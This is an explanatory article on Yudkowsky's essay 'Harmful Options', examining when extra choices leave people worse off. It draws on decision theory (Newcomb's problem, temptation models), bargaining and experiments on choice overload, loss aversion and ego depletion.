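# Yudkowsky's "Harmful Options": why more choices can make people worse off

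## The argument that an extra option cannot hurt, and where it fails

*Harmful Options* is a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, about how an additional choice can leave a person worse off. It appeared on 25 December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog about human reasoning to which Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson both contributed. The essay is part of a series on what Yudkowsky called Fun Theory, the question of what a future worth living in would contain. He gives reasons to doubt that such a future should contain more choice, though it seems an obvious ingredient. He ends by asking whether a well-meaning agent with a much higher vantage point than ours should offer people choices that they are sure to get wrong.

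"Harmful Options" starts from *The Paradox of Choice*, the psychologist Barry Schwartz's popular book on how large selections can make people less happy. Yudkowsky admits in the opening sentence that he had not read the book, only some of the research behind it, so the essay is a poor guide to the psychology. Its lasting interest is in the general argument he sets against Schwartz, which seems to prove that having more options should never cause this kind of harm.

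According to the dominance argument, an extra option cannot hurt. If a person is doing X and someone offers Y, the person can refuse Y if it is worse, losing nothing, or take it if it is better. The argument can also be put mathematically. If u(x) is the value of option x, and a menu is the set of options open to someone at one moment, then adding options to the menu without removing any never lowers the highest u(x) on it, because the previous best option is still available.

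Nobody disputes the mathematics. But getting from a maximum on paper to a person with a menu takes four assumptions:

1. The chooser knows that the new option is worse.
2. Ignoring the new option costs nothing.
3. The old option stays what it was once the new one exists.
4. The chooser takes whatever is best.

An ideal rational agent, an imagined chooser who reasons without effort or error and always takes the option it judges best, loses nothing by ignoring an option. But even a perfect reasoner may lack knowledge, and adding a new option may remove an old one. Yudkowsky limits the dominance argument to extremely idealized agents or situations. Each assumption is tested below, first against theory and then against experiments on people.

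### Newcomb's problem

Yudkowsky's example of an ideal agent comes from Newcomb's problem, a long-running puzzle in decision theory that he had described in January 2008 in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. Omega, a superintelligence (an agent far more capable than any human at nearly all thinking tasks), sets two boxes in front of someone and flies away. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take both boxes or only box B. Omega has put the million in box B if and only if it predicted that the person would take box B alone, and its predictions were right in all of the hundred earlier games.

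Two-boxers reason that Omega has already left, so taking both boxes brings in $1,000 more than taking only box B, whatever box B holds. One-boxers point out that people who take only box B get $1 million.

If a convinced two-boxer can take only box B, Omega predicts that he will take it and fills it, so he leaves with $1,000,000. If he can also take both boxes, Omega predicts that he will and leaves box B empty, so he leaves with $1,000. The extra option costs him $999,000. This happens only if Omega knows about the option when it fills the boxes. If the option were added afterwards and Omega had not foreseen it, the two-boxer would collect $1,001,000.

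Yudkowsky thinks an ideal agent would not regret being allowed to take both boxes, since it would still take only box B and get the million. He describes regretting the permission as "fighting your own ritual of cognition", meaning a fixed procedure of reasoning that a person sticks to even when it loses. His earlier essay argues that Omega rewards a decision, whatever reasoning led to it, so the million is open to anyone who decides differently, and a rational agent should never envy another person's mere choice. On this view, the two-boxer loses money because he fails to take the best available option.

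Defenders of two-boxing deny that the million was ever available to him. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, David Lewis (1981) replies that two-boxers had no choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million to be had when they chose. The philosopher James Joyce, whom Yudkowsky quotes at length, adds that a two-boxer can consistently wish she were the one-boxing type, because she can wish for the other person's options without approving of that person's choice. If that is right, a two-boxer can reasonably regret having the extra option, because adding it reduced the value of "take box B" from a million to nothing before she chose. Both camps accept the figure of $999,000 but disagree about which assumption failed: that the person chooses well, or that the old option stays the same.

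Lewis called the dispute a standoff, and it continues. Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, calls Lewis's reply the "opportunity defence". He argues that it is unavailable to anyone who accepts the usual reading of Frankfurt cases, thought experiments in which a person acts freely although a hidden device would have forced the same act. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents a more damaging case against two-boxers, at least where menus are concerned. Two-boxers follow causal decision theory, which values an act only by what the act would cause.

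In their scenario, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The seller has already put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box he buys therefore has a 25% chance of holding $3, so it is worth 75 cents and he loses 25 cents on average. A causal decision theorist buys anyway. He reasons that the contents are already fixed and that, since he can buy at most one box, the seller must have filled at least one. At least one box must therefore have a 50% or better chance of holding $3, which makes it look worth $1.50 or more.

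The day before, the seller offers not to bring the boxes at all if he gives her 20 cents. He can foresee that he will otherwise buy and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays, even though he could have turned down the boxes for free.

Oesterheld and Conitzer note that a defender of causal decision theory can reply that such a seller could not exist, that the case is irrelevant to judging a theory, that paying is acceptable, or that the theory needs amending. The first reply is weaker than it looks, because a seller who predicts even slightly better than chance can profit from a buyer who does not randomise, if she adjusts the amounts. A buyer who decides by tossing a coin the seller cannot predict avoids exploitation in the basic version, but Oesterheld and Conitzer also construct variants in which the seller can exploit him.

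Yudkowsky's alternative, a theory that favours one-boxing, also has drawbacks. He and Nate Soares set it out in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Wolfgang Schwarz objects that the theory's followers would refuse to pay a blackmailer one dollar to escape ruin, a recommendation he calls insane. So even the claim that extra options cannot hurt ideal agents depends on a disputed account of what an ideal agent would do.

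### What it costs to look

Real choosers are bounded agents, meaning they have limited time, computation or knowledge. Yudkowsky observes that they can easily do worse with strictly more options, because evaluating options takes effort. He illustrates this by saying that anyone could write an invincible chess program in one line of code if the only legal move were the winning one. The program would not need to search for moves or evaluate positions.

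Suppose each position offers 35 legal moves and a program looks four moves deep, counting both sides' moves. It then has 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, lines of play to examine. With one legal move per position, it would have only one. Going from 35 to 36 moves per position adds roughly 179,000 lines, or 12%. The extra lines would not hurt a program with unlimited time, but a program with a time limit has to skip some lines and may skip the one that wins.

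Language models that use software tools can also do worse when given more of them, though the effect seems to depend on the model. In a test from *TimeART* (2026), on questions about data that change over time, the small model Qwen3 8B scored 43.48% with five tools and 40.31% with twenty-one. The extra tools were useful, and a model trained to use them improved from 48.50% to 57.05% with the same increase in tools. In *ComplexMCP* (2026), where the added tools were irrelevant to the task, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did markedly worse once there were more than 300 candidate tools, while the newer Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 largely avoided the problem.

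A bounded agent can defend itself against extra options with little effort by not looking at them. A commenter on *Harmful Options* describes doing this at a restaurant with 64 dishes. Picking one of 64 takes six bits of information, or six yes-or-no questions, but the commenter orders last and copies one of four companions, which takes only two. However, someone who never reads the menu cannot know that the dishes they ignored were worse. The dominance argument holds only if the chooser knows what the new option is worth and can also pass it over without effort, and a bounded agent can rarely do both.

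### Options of unknown value

Other commenters argued that ignorance alone can make an extra option harmful. One wrote that a blind choice between a lady and a tiger is better than a blind choice between a lady and two tigers. The second tiger lowers the prisoner's chance of survival from one half to one third, however long he has to think. This is a good objection to the slogan that more options mean more power, but it works only if the prisoner cannot tell which door was added. If he can, he can ignore that door, and his chance is one half again.

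Midway through the essay, Yudkowsky demonstrates a related trap by asking whether the reader would like to finish the post or watch a "surprising video". The link led to a Rick Astley song, a well-known internet prank. A commenter pointed out that this trick would work on ideal agents too, because the prankster adds an option that he knows the victim overrates. That seems right for a single occasion. An ideal reasoner would consider why a stranger was offering the link and discount it accordingly, so it would not expect the extra option to leave it worse off, but it could still click and regret it. Its estimate is least reliable when the person making the offer knows more than it does.

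All of this assumes that the chooser can put odds on the unknown. In *Pandora's Box Reopened*, the economists Auster and Che (2026) study one who cannot. She faces several closed boxes, each of which costs something to open and contains either a prize of known value or nothing. She may open them in any order and stop when she likes, and if she opens none she gets zero. Since she regards every arrangement of prizes as possible but can't put odds on them, she has no expected gain to maximise. Instead, she chooses the plan that minimises her greatest possible regret, which is the gap between her result and that of an oracle who knows what is in the boxes and opens only the cheapest one that contains a prize.

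Suppose there is one box, the prize is worth 10, and opening the box costs 1. She opens it with probability q. If the box is empty, the oracle would have left it shut, so her average regret is q × 1. If it holds the prize, the oracle would have made 9, so her average regret is (1 − q) × 9. Raising q increases the first regret and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at q = 0.9.

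With more boxes, a searcher can make a new mistake: opening the wrong ones first. Auster and Che prove that her worst case never needs more than one prize among the boxes. If every prize except the easiest to reach is removed, an oracle that knows where the prizes are does just as well, while the searcher can do no better and may take longer or find nothing.

When every box costs the same amount c and the prize is worth u, her best rule for a menu that is not too large is to start with probability q and then open boxes in random order until she finds the prize or runs out. If none of the n boxes has a prize, her average regret is qnc. If one does, she opens (n + 1)/2 boxes on average to find it, where the oracle opens one, and her regret is (1 − q)(u − c) + q(n − 1)c/2. Setting the two equal gives

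q = (u − c) / (u + (n − 1)c/2).

The number of boxes appears only in the denominator, so every added box makes her less likely to begin. For a prize of 10 and a cost of 1:

| Boxes | Chance that she starts | Greatest average regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 5 | 75% | 3.75 |
| 10 | 62% | 6.21 |
| 18 | 49% | 8.76 |
| 20 | 0% | 9.00 |

The drop to zero comes when the menu is so long that finding the prize would cost more than it is worth, even if she knew it was there. Finding it among twenty boxes takes 10.5 openings on average. At that size, the worst case she guards against is one where some box certainly holds the prize, and she stays away because she doesn't know where to start. This is why Auster and Che suggest recommendations as a remedy, or cost differences large enough to indicate an order.

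The dominance argument holds fully for the standard searcher in economics, who comes from a 1979 model by Martin Weitzman. He is a Bayesian who assigns each box an independent probability p of holding the prize and considers a box worth opening if u is greater than c/p. With the values above, c/p is 5 for a box with a one-in-five chance, which is worth opening, and 20 for a box with a one-in-twenty chance, which is not. If a new box fails this test, he never opens it, and his plan for the other boxes doesn't change.

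The regret-minimiser could leave the new box shut without affecting her winnings from the old ones, but she would risk more regret. The extra option changes the standard by which she judges her old plan, because she compares it with what an oracle would do, and the oracle would not ignore a box that might hold the prize.

A sceptic will answer that she should use a better standard, and her current one can certainly lose her money. Suppose each box in fact has an independent, even chance of holding a prize. With five boxes she makes about 5.8 on average, allowing for the times she never starts, but with twenty she makes nothing. Auster and Che defend her rule as a sensible hedge, rather than an emotional bias, for someone who cannot or will not settle on one set of probabilities. That defence is plausible for unfamiliar goods but weak for the weekly shop. The steady decline also depends on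 her being able to commit to a plan. If she reconsiders after every empty box, an extra option can sometimes make her more willing to begin, although a large enough menu still stops her from starting.

### Menus that other people can see

In bargaining, unlike in most of the cases so far, another person also knows the chooser's options. Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house and a seller who knows it. If the buyer announces that he will not go above $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

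The buyer has gained by ruining some of his own options, and anyone who restored them would cost him up to $4,000. As Schelling put it, "freedom may be freedom to capitulate". The tactic fails if the seller cannot see the commitment or can pay the third party to call off the bet. If both sides commit to incompatible prices, there is no sale.

The other party does not need to be a negotiator either. The philosopher David Velleman, in *Against the Right to Die*, repeats Gerald Dworkin's example of a night cashier who is better off unable to open the safe. If he could open it, a cashier with good judgment would do so when threatened, which would make him worth robbing.

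When readers of LessWrong, the forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing on Overcoming Bias, reread the essay in January 2013, they argued about whether these cases are exceptions to the dominance argument. One held that the argument is false for any agent who deals with others who do not fully know how that agent works. If A receives an extra option and turns it down, B learns something about A, and A may have preferred to keep B ignorant. Another replied that the change did more than add an option. A used to have X without B knowing A's preference. Now A must choose between X and Y, and B learns the preference either way, so the original outcome is no longer available. This reader considered other agents just part of the universe and saw no need for a special rule about them.

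The reply is logically correct. If an option includes everything that follows from taking it, then the old option is no longer available, so the dominance argument does not apply and this case is not a counterexample to it. The same can be said of the house sale, and of Newcomb's problem as two-boxers understand it. But the argument then covers only additions that leave everything else exactly as it was, and a person deciding whether to make an offer may have no such addition available. Velleman's example is a dinner invitation. Before it arrives, the guest is absent by default. The host cannot invite him without changing this, because he can then be absent only by declining. Velleman notes that asking him first whether he would like to be invited would usually put him in the same awkward position.

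## Choosing from a large menu: what the experiments show

In *Harmful Options*, Yudkowsky thinks that a diner is likely to be happier choosing from two desserts than from fourteen, even though no predictor or bargaining partner is involved and most diners can tell a good dessert from a bad one. His reason is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. A diner who eats one dessert passes up one other on the short menu and thirteen on the long one. If every dessert she passes up feels like a loss, the longer menu adds twelve losses. Yudkowsky says that when he orders dessert at all, he does it quickly and then puts the menu away so that he doesn't look at the rest.

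He also thinks that comparison can spoil a good choice. A luxury car looks splendid next to a Crown Victoria, a plain American sedan. In a wider range of cars, it is slower than the Ferrari, more expensive than the Saab 9-5, less fuel-efficient than the Prius and not quite as handsome as the Mustang. Even if none of these rivals is better overall, the buyer ends up comparing her car with an imaginary one that combines the best feature of each. Adding models to the showroom can only improve that imaginary car.

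Barry Schwartz, whose book prompted the essay, gives a similar account. In *The Tyranny of Choice*, a magazine article from the same year as the book, Schwartz (2004) describes a study by Lyle Brenner and collaborators, who asked people to put a price on a magazine subscription or on a flight to an attractive destination. People who priced an item in a group of four consistently gave it a lower price than people who priced it alone. Schwartz suggests that someone who compares *Newsweek* with *People* may find *Newsweek* more informative but less entertaining, and that the loss counts for more than the gain. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, a gain of one unit and an equal loss lower *Newsweek*'s value by one unit, and each further magazine that compares in the same way lowers it by another.

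Schwartz adds that a large selection raises expectations. He was content with a so-so wine he once bought in a tiny seaside town, where the grocery stocked about a dozen. He thinks the same bottle would have disappointed him if he had chosen it from hundreds, and that he would have had himself to blame. He says life without any choice would be unlivable, but he thinks the benefits of extra options level off while the bad feelings accelerate, so happiness first rises with the number of options and then falls.

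### How much a forgone dessert weighs

Yudkowsky puts the ratio of pain to pleasure at between 2 and 2.5. The traditional figure of 2.25 came from 25 graduate students. The best current estimate is slightly lower. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Correcting for publication bias lowers this to about 1.74, according to *Loss aversion*, a glossary entry from The Behavioral Scientist.

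These numbers may well not apply to dessert, since such estimates most often come from choices between gambles for money. In a working paper with almost the same title, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) explain that they left out studies of the gap between buying and selling prices because most had not set out to estimate loss aversion. They also cite an earlier meta-analysis of how consumers choose between brands, which found a ratio of 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model.

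Loss aversion may vanish for small stakes, such as a slice of cake. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, a page from an atlas of replications, records that Zeif and Yechiam ran five studies with 2,001 people in 2022, presenting gains and losses symmetrically and in random order. They found no loss aversion for small amounts. They did find it when they used the method of an earlier study that had found it, so the result seems to depend on how the experimenter asks.

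Even an exact estimate of the ratio wouldn't establish that the diner experiences the other thirteen desserts as losses, since she never had them. Suppose each dessert is worth 1 to her and each one forgone counts as a loss at double weight. With two on the menu she ends up at 1 − 2 = −1, and with fourteen at 1 − 26 = −25. Taken literally, this arithmetic implies that she would do better to skip dessert in either case, yet people order dessert and enjoy it. They must feel the forgone options faintly, or feel only one or two of them.

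The following illustration, which is not in Yudkowsky's essay, shows how strong the feeling would have to be. Let the value of each dessert be a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The diner takes the best one, and her satisfaction is its value minus k times the value of the second best. With n desserts, the best is worth n/(n + 1) on average and the runner-up (n − 1)/(n + 1), so her expected satisfaction is

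(1 − k) + (2k − 1)/(n + 1).

| Weight on the runner-up (k) | Two desserts | Fourteen desserts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.28 |

The longer menu makes her worse off only if k, the weight she gives the runner-up, is greater than one half. It raises the average value of the dessert she eats from 0.67 to 0.93, a gain Yudkowsky leaves out when he counts the losses. But it raises the average value of the runner-up by twice as much, from 0.33 to 0.87, so the two effects cancel when k is one half.

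Loss aversion makes that threshold easier to pass but doesn't guarantee that she will pass it. She has to feel more than half of the runner-up's value as a loss if losses and gains weigh the same, but only a little over a quarter if losses weigh about twice as much. We can only learn from experiments whether people feel that much loss.

### Jam, chocolate and fifty experiments

The psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published the best-known experiments on choice overload, the hypothesis that a larger menu makes people less willing to choose or less satisfied with what they chose. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) describe these experiments in their meta-analysis, *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*. In one, reported in 2000, Iyengar and Lepper set up a tasting table at the entrance to an upscale grocery store with either 6 or 24 exotic jams. Everyone who came to the table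 received a coupon for $1 off any jam of that brand. The large display attracted more people, but only 3% of those who saw it bought a jam, compared with 30% of those who saw the small one.

They also let people choose a chocolate from either 6 kinds or 30. People choosing from 30 enjoyed making the choice more, though they found it harder and more frustrating. They rated the chocolate they picked at 5.5 out of 7, while people choosing from 6 rated theirs at 6.3. At the end, 48% of the people who chose from 6 took a box of chocolates instead of money as payment, compared with 12% of those who chose from 30.

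The chocolate experiment is much better evidence for Yudkowsky's claim than the jam experiment, because Iyengar and Lepper asked people how much they liked the chocolate they had eaten. A shopper who walks past 24 jams without buying one may be no less happy.

Neither result has held up well. Scheibehenne repeated the jam study in an upscale German supermarket, with 504 people compared with 249 in the original, and found no harm from the larger display. Greifeneder repeated the chocolate study and found no difference between the menus, and a version with jelly beans also failed to reproduce the effect. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd then pooled 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. Most compared a menu of five or six options with one of 24 to 30. For each experiment, they calculated the difference between the two groups in standard deviations, with positive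 numbers meaning that the larger menu did worse. The difference was 0.77 in the jam study and 0.88 in the chocolate study, but the average over all the experiments was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.12.

The results varied more than chance alone would explain, so an average near zero could conceal large effects in both directions. At one extreme (−1.89), people ate more jelly beans when a neatly organised assortment was larger. At the other (1.21), people choosing chocolates under time pressure were less satisfied with a larger menu. But those two results came from samples of 18 and 21 people. When Scheibehenne and colleagues removed the six highest and six lowest results, the average stayed at zero and most of the unexplained variation disappeared. They also found more overload in journal articles than in unpublished manuscripts, and less in later experiments than in earlier ones.

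They also looked for the rise and fall that Schwartz predicts, but a curve based on the size of the larger menu explained only 2% of the variation. This is weak evidence against him, because so many of the larger menus were similar in size.

### When a large menu does hurt

People who already know what they want reliably gain from a larger menu. In one of Alexander Chernev's experiments, people picked a chocolate from 4 or 16. Those with an ideal chocolate in mind stood by their choice more firmly after choosing from 16 (−0.36 on the same scale), and those without one stood by it less firmly (0.72). This is why experimenters tend to use exotic jams. With familiar ones, people would go straight to their favourite and ignore the others, as they should according to the dominance argument.

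The way a menu describes its options matters too. Greifeneder, Scheibehenne and Kleber asked people to choose from 6 or 30 pencils. The larger menu made people considerably less satisfied when the descriptions mentioned six attributes (0.81), but not when they mentioned only one (−0.12). Likewise, a larger menu of MP3 players made people less satisfied when the descriptions covered nine attributes (0.54), but not four (−0.28). These experiments were small and the choices were hypothetical, but they are the closest thing in this literature to a test of Yudkowsky's car, which seems worse because something else can beat it in so many respects.

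The order of decisions may also matter. Gao and Simonson found overload when people first picked an item and then decided whether to buy it, but not when they first decided to buy and then picked. They argue that people deciding whether to buy at all consider the selection as a whole, which becomes more attractive as it grows, while people who start by picking consider how much one item stands out from the others. If they are right, a diner who decides to have dessert before choosing one should be less likely to be put off by a long menu than a diner who chooses a dessert first and then decides whether to order it.

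In 2015 Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman grouped such findings under four conditions that make overload more likely. *Let Me Think About It* (Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri, 2025) summarises these as a complex set of options, a difficult task, uncertain preferences, and the goal of finding the best option rather than a good enough one. The pencils illustrate complexity, the hurried chocolate-eaters illustrate a difficult task, and Chernev's participants who had no ideal chocolate in mind illustrate uncertain preferences.

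Schwartz puts most weight on the goal of finding the best option. He calls people who pursue it maximisers, and people who stop at the first acceptable option satisficers. In his surveys, maximisers were less happy, more prone to regret and more depressed, but this correlation does not show that long menus make them unhappy. Scheibehenne and colleagues report that the experiments testing whether maximisers suffer more from large menus did not establish that they do, though a better measure of maximising might change this.

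### Shoppers, donors and voters

Later experiments have used much larger samples than the tasting-table studies. *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers*, in UCLA Anderson Review, summarises an experiment that Xiaoyang Long and seven colleagues ran on the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba. When a customer asked a seller about a product and did not buy anything within five minutes, the platform automatically sent a message recommending it. The researchers varied whether the message showed that product alone or with one, two or three similar ones. More than 1.6 million people viewed a message. Those who saw two products were the most likely to click and to buy, and adding a third or fourth reduced both.

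This is strong evidence that a few extra options can put people off, at least in a message they hadn't asked for, but weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's explanation. About two thirds of the fall in purchases came from people who never began a new search, much as Auster and Che's searcher stays away from a long row of boxes. These people had not yet chosen anything, so they had no forgone options to regret. The researchers suggest that they anticipated regret, but they may equally have been unwilling to look through a longer message. The experiment measured clicks and purchases, so it cannot show whether anyone was less happy.

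Yeganloo and colleagues did ask about satisfaction. Their 2,248 British participants each picked a cause, such as animal welfare, and then twice received 100 tokens worth £1.25 in total, which they could keep or give to local charities from a list of either 5 or 40. The longer list increased donations by about five tokens a round, although the researchers had predicted it would reduce them. Among people who could support only one charity, those who saw the long list both times were more satisfied than those who saw the short list both times (3.75 against 3.60 on a five-point scale). They also found the choice harder and reported about 0.15 points more regret.

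The researchers interpret this as choice deprivation, meaning that people suffer from having too few options. They formed this interpretation after seeing the data, so it needs a fresh test, but their original prediction of overload still failed. Their design also made overload less likely than it may be in other settings. Participants had given at least £50 to charity in the past year, and they chose a cause before seeing any list, which removed much of their uncertainty about what they wanted.

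Yudkowsky's explanation of the dessert example depends on the options being mutually exclusive, since a diner who can have everything passes nothing up. Some donors in the experiment could divide their tokens among as many charities as they liked, including every charity on the list of five. They gave about 16 more tokens per round than donors limited to one charity, but their satisfaction and regret were practically the same. If regret came mainly from the options that a choice rules out, they should have felt less of it. However, giving away £1.25 is not much like choosing a dessert, so the result may not apply to Yudkowsky's example.

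A large menu can also make people choose badly without noticing. In *Candidate Set Size and Voting Behavior*, Haruhara (2026) studied 165 municipal elections in Tokyo, each with 25 to 82 candidates. Households receive a pamphlet with a box for every candidate, and a lottery decides who appears on which page. Candidates on the front page are no better on average than those on inside pages, but being there raises their chance of winning by about 4 percentage points. Each additional candidate lengthens the pamphlet, which adds 0.322 points to this advantage, or 8% of its usual size. If the relationship is linear, as Haruhara assumes, ten more candidates would nearly double the advantage.

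Voters can keep the pamphlet at home for days, so time pressure does not explain this well. Many of them seem to read the first page and stop. The method measures only the effect of a longer pamphlet, not how voters feel. Someone who stops at page one may be content with her vote. If the extra candidates harm her, they do so by making her miss someone she would have preferred, as with the bounded agent rather than the disappointed diner.

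### Anxious, or worse off?

According to a commenter on *Harmful Options*, the philosopher David Schmidtz objects that Schwartz has shown only that more choices make people anxious and confused. The commenter says Schwartz admitted to Schmidtz that this is not the same as a net loss of utility. The report is second-hand, but the distinction is sound. The British donors, for example, found it harder to choose from the longer list and felt more regret, yet they were more satisfied.

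The original chocolate study is harder to dismiss in this way. People who chose from thirty chocolates enjoyed choosing more than people who chose from six, but liked their chocolate less. They seem to have been less satisfied with the result, as Yudkowsky's explanation predicts. But Scheibehenne and colleagues point out that satisfaction can refer to the whole experience, the process of deciding or the option chosen. They suspect that participants mix these up, so a low rating for the chocolate might partly reflect a tiresome decision.

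Schwartz claims that abundant choice reduces well-being overall. His evidence is that the proportion of Americans who called themselves "very happy" fell by about 5 percent over thirty years in which the economy more than doubled. This is weak evidence, because so much else changed in those years, and he concedes that no single factor explains the decline.

He reports that maximisers tend to make objectively better choices than satisficers but to feel worse about them. Whether this leaves them worse off depends on whether well-being is a matter of how life feels or of getting the better thing. Yudkowsky's claim about desserts concerns happiness, so he does not have to settle that question, but he does have to show that the diner's discomfort outweighs her pleasure in a better dessert.

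The experiments give no reason to think that a long dessert menu makes diners in general worse off. If people are, on average, about as satisfied with thirty options as with six, a menu of fourteen is unlikely to hurt them. Someone who came for the crème brûlée should prefer the long menu, which is more likely to include it. A long menu could plausibly hurt a diner with no favourite who has to choose among fourteen unfamiliar desserts, each with a paragraph of description, while a waiter stands over her. Yudkowsky's car buyer is in that position more often than his diner, because cars differ in many ways and few people buy enough of them to know what they like.

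## How an option can harm someone who refuses it

A diner who regrets passing up thirteen desserts has lost something only because some of them were good. In *Harmful Options*, Yudkowsky also argues that an option can harm people who never take it or even seriously consider it. His examples include a cookie, a shortcut in a computer game and a forced choice between two evils. These involve different harms, though he moves between them as if they made a single point. Resisting the cookie takes effort, the shortcut makes the long way round seem pointless, and the forced choice makes someone responsible for a terrible outcome.

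### The cookie experiment

Yudkowsky recalls an experiment in which people who refused a cookie did worse on later mental tests than people who ate one or were never offered one. He concludes that resisting temptation uses up mental energy.

He seems to be thinking of the first experiment in *Ego depletion* (1998), by the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues. They sat hungry students in front of chocolates, freshly baked cookies and a bowl of radishes. They told some to eat only the radishes and others to eat only the sweets, and gave a third group no food. Then all the students tried to trace geometric figures, not knowing that the task was impossible. The radish-eaters gave up after about 8 minutes, compared with about 19 for those who ate sweets and 21 for those without food.

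Yudkowsky remembers the comparison groups correctly, but the experimenters had told the radish-eaters not to eat the chocolates, so they were not turning down an offer. The experiment also measured how long people persisted at an impossible task, where giving up early is arguably the better decision.

Baumeister's group attributed the result to ego depletion, the hypothesis that using self-control on one task leaves less of it for the next. Large replications have found little sign of this when the first task is short. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016), by Martin Hagger and colleagues, pooled data from 23 laboratories and 2,141 people. People who had used self-control on the first task did 0.04 standard deviations worse on the second, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.15. The study whose procedure they used had found a difference of 0.69, according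 to Discover Magazine.

*A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) used tasks that specialists considered typical of the field. In 20 of the 36 laboratories, people crossed out every letter "e" on a page, then either carried on or followed a harder rule that went against the habit they had just formed. Afterwards they traced unsolvable figures, as in 1998. Across all the laboratories, which tested 3,531 people, the difference was 0.06, which could easily have been due to chance.

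The difference in time spent on the figures, the measure closest to the original, was 0.15. That is probably not due to chance, but it is small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had followed the harder rule would quit first only about 54% of the time. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (Dang, Barker and colleagues, 2020) found a similarly small difference of 0.10 with other tasks in 12 laboratories.

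A longer first task gives a clearer result. In *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had people do 30 to 40 minutes of demanding mental work before the second task. They found differences of 0.31 to 0.35 across 14 samples and 2,078 people.

Baumeister, in *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, thinks this should settle the matter in his favour. He says that earlier attempts failed mainly because they never tired people out. The data from Vohs and colleagues give him some support. Across all the laboratories, people found the harder version of the first task much more effortful (an average difference of 1.64) but felt only slightly more tired (0.24). Inzlicht, in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, replies that the new study has found ordinary fatigue, which a few minutes of resisting cookies would not produce.

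Inzlicht's argument is stronger for Yudkowsky's cookie example, because declining a plate of cookies takes less effort than half an hour of hard mental work. Sitting beside an open box of them all day might come closer, but none of these replications used resisting a temptation as the first task.

### What it costs to resist

Resisting temptation can be unpleasant even if it doesn't weaken later self-control. In *Temptation and Self-Control*, the economists Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) consider someone who in the morning would rather have a vegetarian lunch than a hamburger, but knows that she will crave the hamburger at noon. She may prefer a restaurant that serves only vegetarian food to one that serves both, even if she expects to order the vegetarian dish at either. The second restaurant would impose a temptation cost, which is what a person loses by resisting an attractive option, even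 when she succeeds.

In their model, every option x has a considered value u(x), which is what it would be worth if it were the only thing available, and a pull v(x). The value of a menu is

largest u(x) + v(x) on the menu − largest v(x) on the menu.

The person chooses the option with the highest sum of considered value and temptation. Her payoff is that option's considered value minus the difference between the temptation of the most tempting option available and that of the one she chose.

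Suppose a game has only a hard route, with a considered value of 10 and a pull of 1. The menu is worth 11 − 1 = 10. Now add a shortcut with a considered value of 4 and a pull of 5. The shortcut's sum is 9 and the hard route's is 11, so the player still takes the hard route. But the menu is now worth 11 − 5 = 6, so the shortcut leaves her 4 worse off even though she never uses it.

Changing only the pull of the shortcut gives:

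| Pull of the shortcut | What she does | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses it | 10 |
| 3 | Refuses it | 8 |
| 5 | Refuses it | 6 |
| 6 | Refuses it | 5 |
| 9 | Takes it | 4 |

A stronger pull hurts her more until she gives in, and after that it makes no difference. So in this model, refusing an option never hurts her more than taking it would. An option with no more pull than the hard route does her no harm, however bad it is. This fits the experience of a commenter on *Harmful Options*, who finds that clearly bad choices take no willpower to reject. The commenter also enjoys rejecting them, which conflicts with the model's assumption that an option nobody takes can never make anyone better off.

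In the usual economic models of self-control, people overweight the present, and a person has a reason to remove a temptation only if she expects to give in to it. In *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, Toussaert (2018) looked for people who would remove a temptation they expected to resist. Her 120 participants each wrote down a strange event from their own lives, and an assistant picked the most entertaining story. The participants then had to watch a number that changed every second for about 45 minutes. At five random prompts, they earned $2 if they reported the number correctly. Anyone who read the winning story during the task would be paid for only four of the five prompts.

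Beforehand, participants ranked three arrangements: no access to the story, guaranteed access, or a free choice during the task. Forty-three put no access first and the free choice second, as Gul and Pesendorfer would expect of someone who is tempted but resists. If people had ranked at random, about nine would have chosen this order. Only one of the 43 predicted that a person with the same ranking would read the story. Toussaert gave 27 of the 43 the free choice anyway, and only one read the story. But nearly as many participants, 41, ranked the free choice first.

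Twenty-five of the 43 were willing to give up money or extra time to have the story removed. This is weaker evidence of a temptation cost than it looks, because the average offer among the 43 was worth 14 cents, and someone who saw a 7% risk of giving in might pay that much just to protect the $2. Toussaert's questions about what people expected to do were too coarse to rule out such a small risk.

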